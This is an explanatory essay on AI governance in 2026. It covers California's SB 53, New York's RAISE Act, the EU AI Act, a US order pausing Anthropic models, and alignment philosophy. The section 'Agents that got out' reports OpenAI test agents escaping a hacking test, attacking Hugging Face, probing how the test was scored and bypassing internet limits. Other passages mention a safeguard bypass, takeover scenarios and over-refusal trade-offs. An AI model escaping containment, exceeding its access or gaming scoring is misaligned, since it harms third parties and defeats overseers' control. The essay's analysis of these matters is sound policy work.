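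SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so one could add safeguards once a model can help a biology student make a weapon, and another only once it can help a professional. Both would comply if they followed their frameworks. By contrast, the NRC's commissioners chose one goal for every American reactor.

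California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees responsible for handling these risks if they report a serious danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A developer that breaks its framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

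The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws, as Ziosi and twelve co-authors explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Acting too early could entrench bad rules, and waiting could leave people exposed. So the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials a way to check it. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma if the evidence arrives in time and somebody acts on it.

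New York started with a stronger law. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). An amendment in March 2026 replaced it with a text much closer to California's. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

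The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as California does, but it requires companies to describe their frameworks "in detail" and to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the Department of Financial Services may impose further reporting duties. After the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York officials could therefore make some of the choices that California left to companies.

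### Europe's longer list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than catastrophes. A company that offers a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

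Systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", a phrase that could mean almost anything. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They then decide how much of each risk is acceptable and justify their decision to the European Commission's AI Office.

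Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is up to €600 million.

The AI Act also bans some uses. Since February 2025, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. A 2026 amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislators evidently could agree on some judgments about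 how people should use AI without needing to share the same reasons. For example, one opponent of emotion recognition may think it invades privacy, while another thinks it doesn't work.

The Act is less definite about "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants. Companies must reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level, which the Act doesn't specify. European standards bodies are writing the technical details. The 2026 amendment postponed the companies' duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that risk-based rules work well for harms that are easy to measure, but otherwise tend to let private firms choose which values to protect. They also note that rights can conflict, and want democratic bodies to choose between them. The EU's bans partly meet that demand, but having a standards committee define "acceptable"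 risk does not.

### Stopping a release by letter

The American government's strongest action on AI in 2026 relied on none of these laws. On 2 June President Trump created a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not block foreign nationals alone at short notice.

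Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. Anthropic said the method was narrow and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He relied on a 2018 power that the department had apparently never used. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that experts doubted whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A person close to Anthropic also said the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

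On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again. The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group first, at the government's request.

The government showed it could act within days, and neither California's law nor New York's would have let officials stop the release. But it never published a standard for how secure a model's safeguards must be. It had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials were responding to the danger or to the quarrel. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Anthropic said the government should be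 able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

| | Harms covered | Who decides how much risk is too much | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Listed catastrophes | Each developer | No |
| EU, most powerful models | Systemic risks | The developer, then the Commission | Yes |
| EU, banned uses | Listed uses | Legislators | Yes |
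| US export-control letter | National security | Commerce Secretary | Yes, on a disputed legal basis |

### A product that acts on values

Engineers have to decide how safe to make a nuclear reactor. AI developers also have to decide how a chatbot should respond when a user asks whether abortion is wrong or wants help hiding an affair. Even a refusal to answer reflects a choice by the developer. This is one reason to think that AI needs more agreement about values than earlier technologies did.

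Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and don't have to discover which morality is true. He discussed three ways of finding such principles. Developers could look for ones that many traditions already support, possibly including human rights, as a worldwide version of Rawls's overlapping consensus. They could combine people's opinions by voting, but would then face the problem described by Arrow's theorem. Or they could use Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and have people choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

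Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil with about 2,500 people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). Participants played a game in which some had better land for harvesting trees than others, and chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's harvest or help the worst-placed players. Those who didn't know which land they would get chose to help the worst-placed more often than those who did. So the veil seems useful for disputes about sharing benefits. It would help less with abortion, because someone who thinks a fetus is a person objects on its behalf, not her own. If the veil also hid her moral beliefs, she would have little basis for choosing.

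*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each box it moves, and a vase stands in its way. Knocking the vase over saves enough time to move five more boxes, but the vase is worth as much to the owner as moving fifty. The robot gains five points by breaking the vase, while the owner has a net loss equal to the value of moving 45 boxes.

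A human worker on the same bonus would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows what other people expect, and a court could fill the gap in a dispute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nobody can write complete instructions for a robot or a worker, so AI systems need to draw on the same norms and institutions. Their argument explains how people cooperate without fully specifying their values. Relying on norms works less well where they conflict, and no court could review the millions of answers that a chatbot gives every day.

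Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors think developers should expect the conflict to continue. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), they reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics. They want AI systems to follow the norms of the setting where they are used. Communities could keep adjusting those norms, and many bodies would share authority. A religious school and a sexual health clinic, for example, could have the same model discuss sex differently. Like the EU's opt-out for GM maize, this should work best when the effects stay local.

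Somebody still has to speak for each community. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which 30 community organisations helped train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The researchers then used majority votes to turn people's comparisons of images into training data. The trained model did better than the original, but many comparisons had ended in "neutral", which a majority vote can't easily represent. Mushkani argues that people need a way to challenge the criteria and how votes are counted, as well as a model with more varied results.

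Changing the model may not be enough either. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can follow its owner's wishes perfectly and still harm other people. For example, a user wants friendship, but the platform measures how long she scrolls, and investors look at the revenue. They propose recording why people value things as well as what they choose, but admit this is still mostly theoretical. Their diagnosis supports regulating the companies, as the older oversight bodies do.

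Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more pessimistic argument, that no fixed statement of values can reliably guide a highly capable AI system. He combines three problems:

1. Data about what people choose can't show what they ought to choose. Someone may prefer an answer out of conviction or on a whim, and the data look the same.
2. If Berlin is right, some values have no common scale, so no formula can rank them all correctly.
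3. AI changes the world in which its developers wrote the values down. They may define consent as a user's explicit approval, for example, but users may later approve almost anything because the system has learned to win their trust.

A solution to one problem can fail because of another. A developer could give a model several goals without ranking them, but the model must still choose between them when it acts, and by then the meaning of those goals may have changed. Spizzirri says these problems become a trap when people stop revising the specification. He prefers systems whose values keep developing as they interact with people.

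This is a strong argument against freezing a list of values, but a weaker one against lists that people revise, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. His alternative also makes oversight harder, because an auditor who tests a model in March learns little about how it will behave in June if its values have changed since.

### Rules that start out of date

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

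New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about eighteen months later. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time. That wouldn't make models twenty times as dangerous, and METR, which measures task length, mostly uses software tasks and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Still, a law that listed particular capabilities could easily be out of date before it took effect.

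The new laws allow for some of this. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, and the European Commission can adjust its computing threshold without a new law. Companies can update their own frameworks fastest, which is an advantage of letting them set the thresholds. But this freedom also lets a company relax a threshold just as its next model is about to cross it. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, but the company must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

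### Agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. Hundreds of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week after the attack, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

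OpenAI could contain this error because it could stop its agents. The week's delay is more worrying, because in that time an agent that copied itself to other computers or published a dangerous model could do permanent damage. Lindblom's small steps and Wildavsky's trial and error both depend on noticing mistakes before they become irreversible.

It also isn't clear that SB 53 required a report. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. It treats a model deceiving its developer as one only if the deception gets around the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Aviation and nuclear regulators learn a lot from near misses, but an AI company may not have to report one.

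OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September another agent got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). These pauses show that a developer can stop when it sees a danger. But OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and its rivals were free to continue. Like any delay, the pauses are worthwhile only if researchers use the time to learn something.

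### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments can manage AI much as they managed earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to adapt.

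Narayanan and Kapoor also think much of the protection must come from outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a user selling shoes from one committing fraud, but an email service can block a thousand suspicious messages from one sender. They favour making society more resilient, as Wildavsky did. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards. If they are right, the problem of disagreement about values is smaller than it seems, because hospitals, banks and their regulators could apply standards they already have without waiting for a complete list of values for AI.

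The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view because it didn't depend on customers adopting anything. The agents did the damage during a test inside the company that made them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that poor containment is a familiar problem with known remedies, such as the air locks that biologists agreed on at Asilomar. They would be partly right, since OpenAI plainly didn't isolate the agents well enough. But AI agents can study their containment and look for a way out, which bacteria can't do.

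Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors make a broader objection in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Developers could then build far more capable systems without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt the current ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress could accelerate so much, since researchers also need experiments and experience from the real world, which take time.

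Later in 2025 both sides wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, and that transparency, audits and incident reports would help. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if vastly more capable systems arrived within a few years. They disagree mainly about a forecast, and they can support many of the same laws before they know whose forecast is right.

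### Agreeing about disasters but not about behaviour

California, New York and the EU's code all include mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers developers must address. This agreement is unsurprising, because almost anyone, whatever their values, has a reason to prevent an engineered epidemic. For catastrophes like these, governments can probably use thresholds, inspections and reporting duties without first agreeing on deeper values, as they did for nuclear reactors.

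People disagree about what "safe" means once it covers more than catastrophes. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition system to compare photos of members of Congress with arrest photos. A disproportionate 40% of the system's false matches were of people of colour, and the ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for police. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the required level of confidence too low for such a serious use. More testing could show how often each setting fails, but it couldn't settle whether Amazon must protect people from customers who choose the wrong one.

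Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, try to extend the agreement by giving every AI system the same minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Communities could choose their own trade-offs above that minimum. They argue that training on people's approval is a poor substitute, because users say they want honesty but reward flattery. Accuracy and honesty are good candidates for wide agreement. Respect for the law is harder to agree on, because laws differ and some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims. If a required claim is false, a model that repeats it to obey the law is being dishonest. Kazeev and Phan suggest that the model should refuse to discuss the subject where the law permits, and acknowledge that where it doesn't, the developer must obey or leave the country.

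Preventing a catastrophe can also depend on deciding how a model should behave. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about dangerous viruses, and ten of them want to make a weapon. One filter stops nine of the ten but also refuses 5% of everyone else, or about 50,000 students, doctors and researchers. A stricter filter stops all ten but refuses about 200,000 other people. People who all want to prevent an epidemic may still disagree about whether stopping the tenth attacker justifies refusing another 150,000 people, some of whom may be working on a vaccine.
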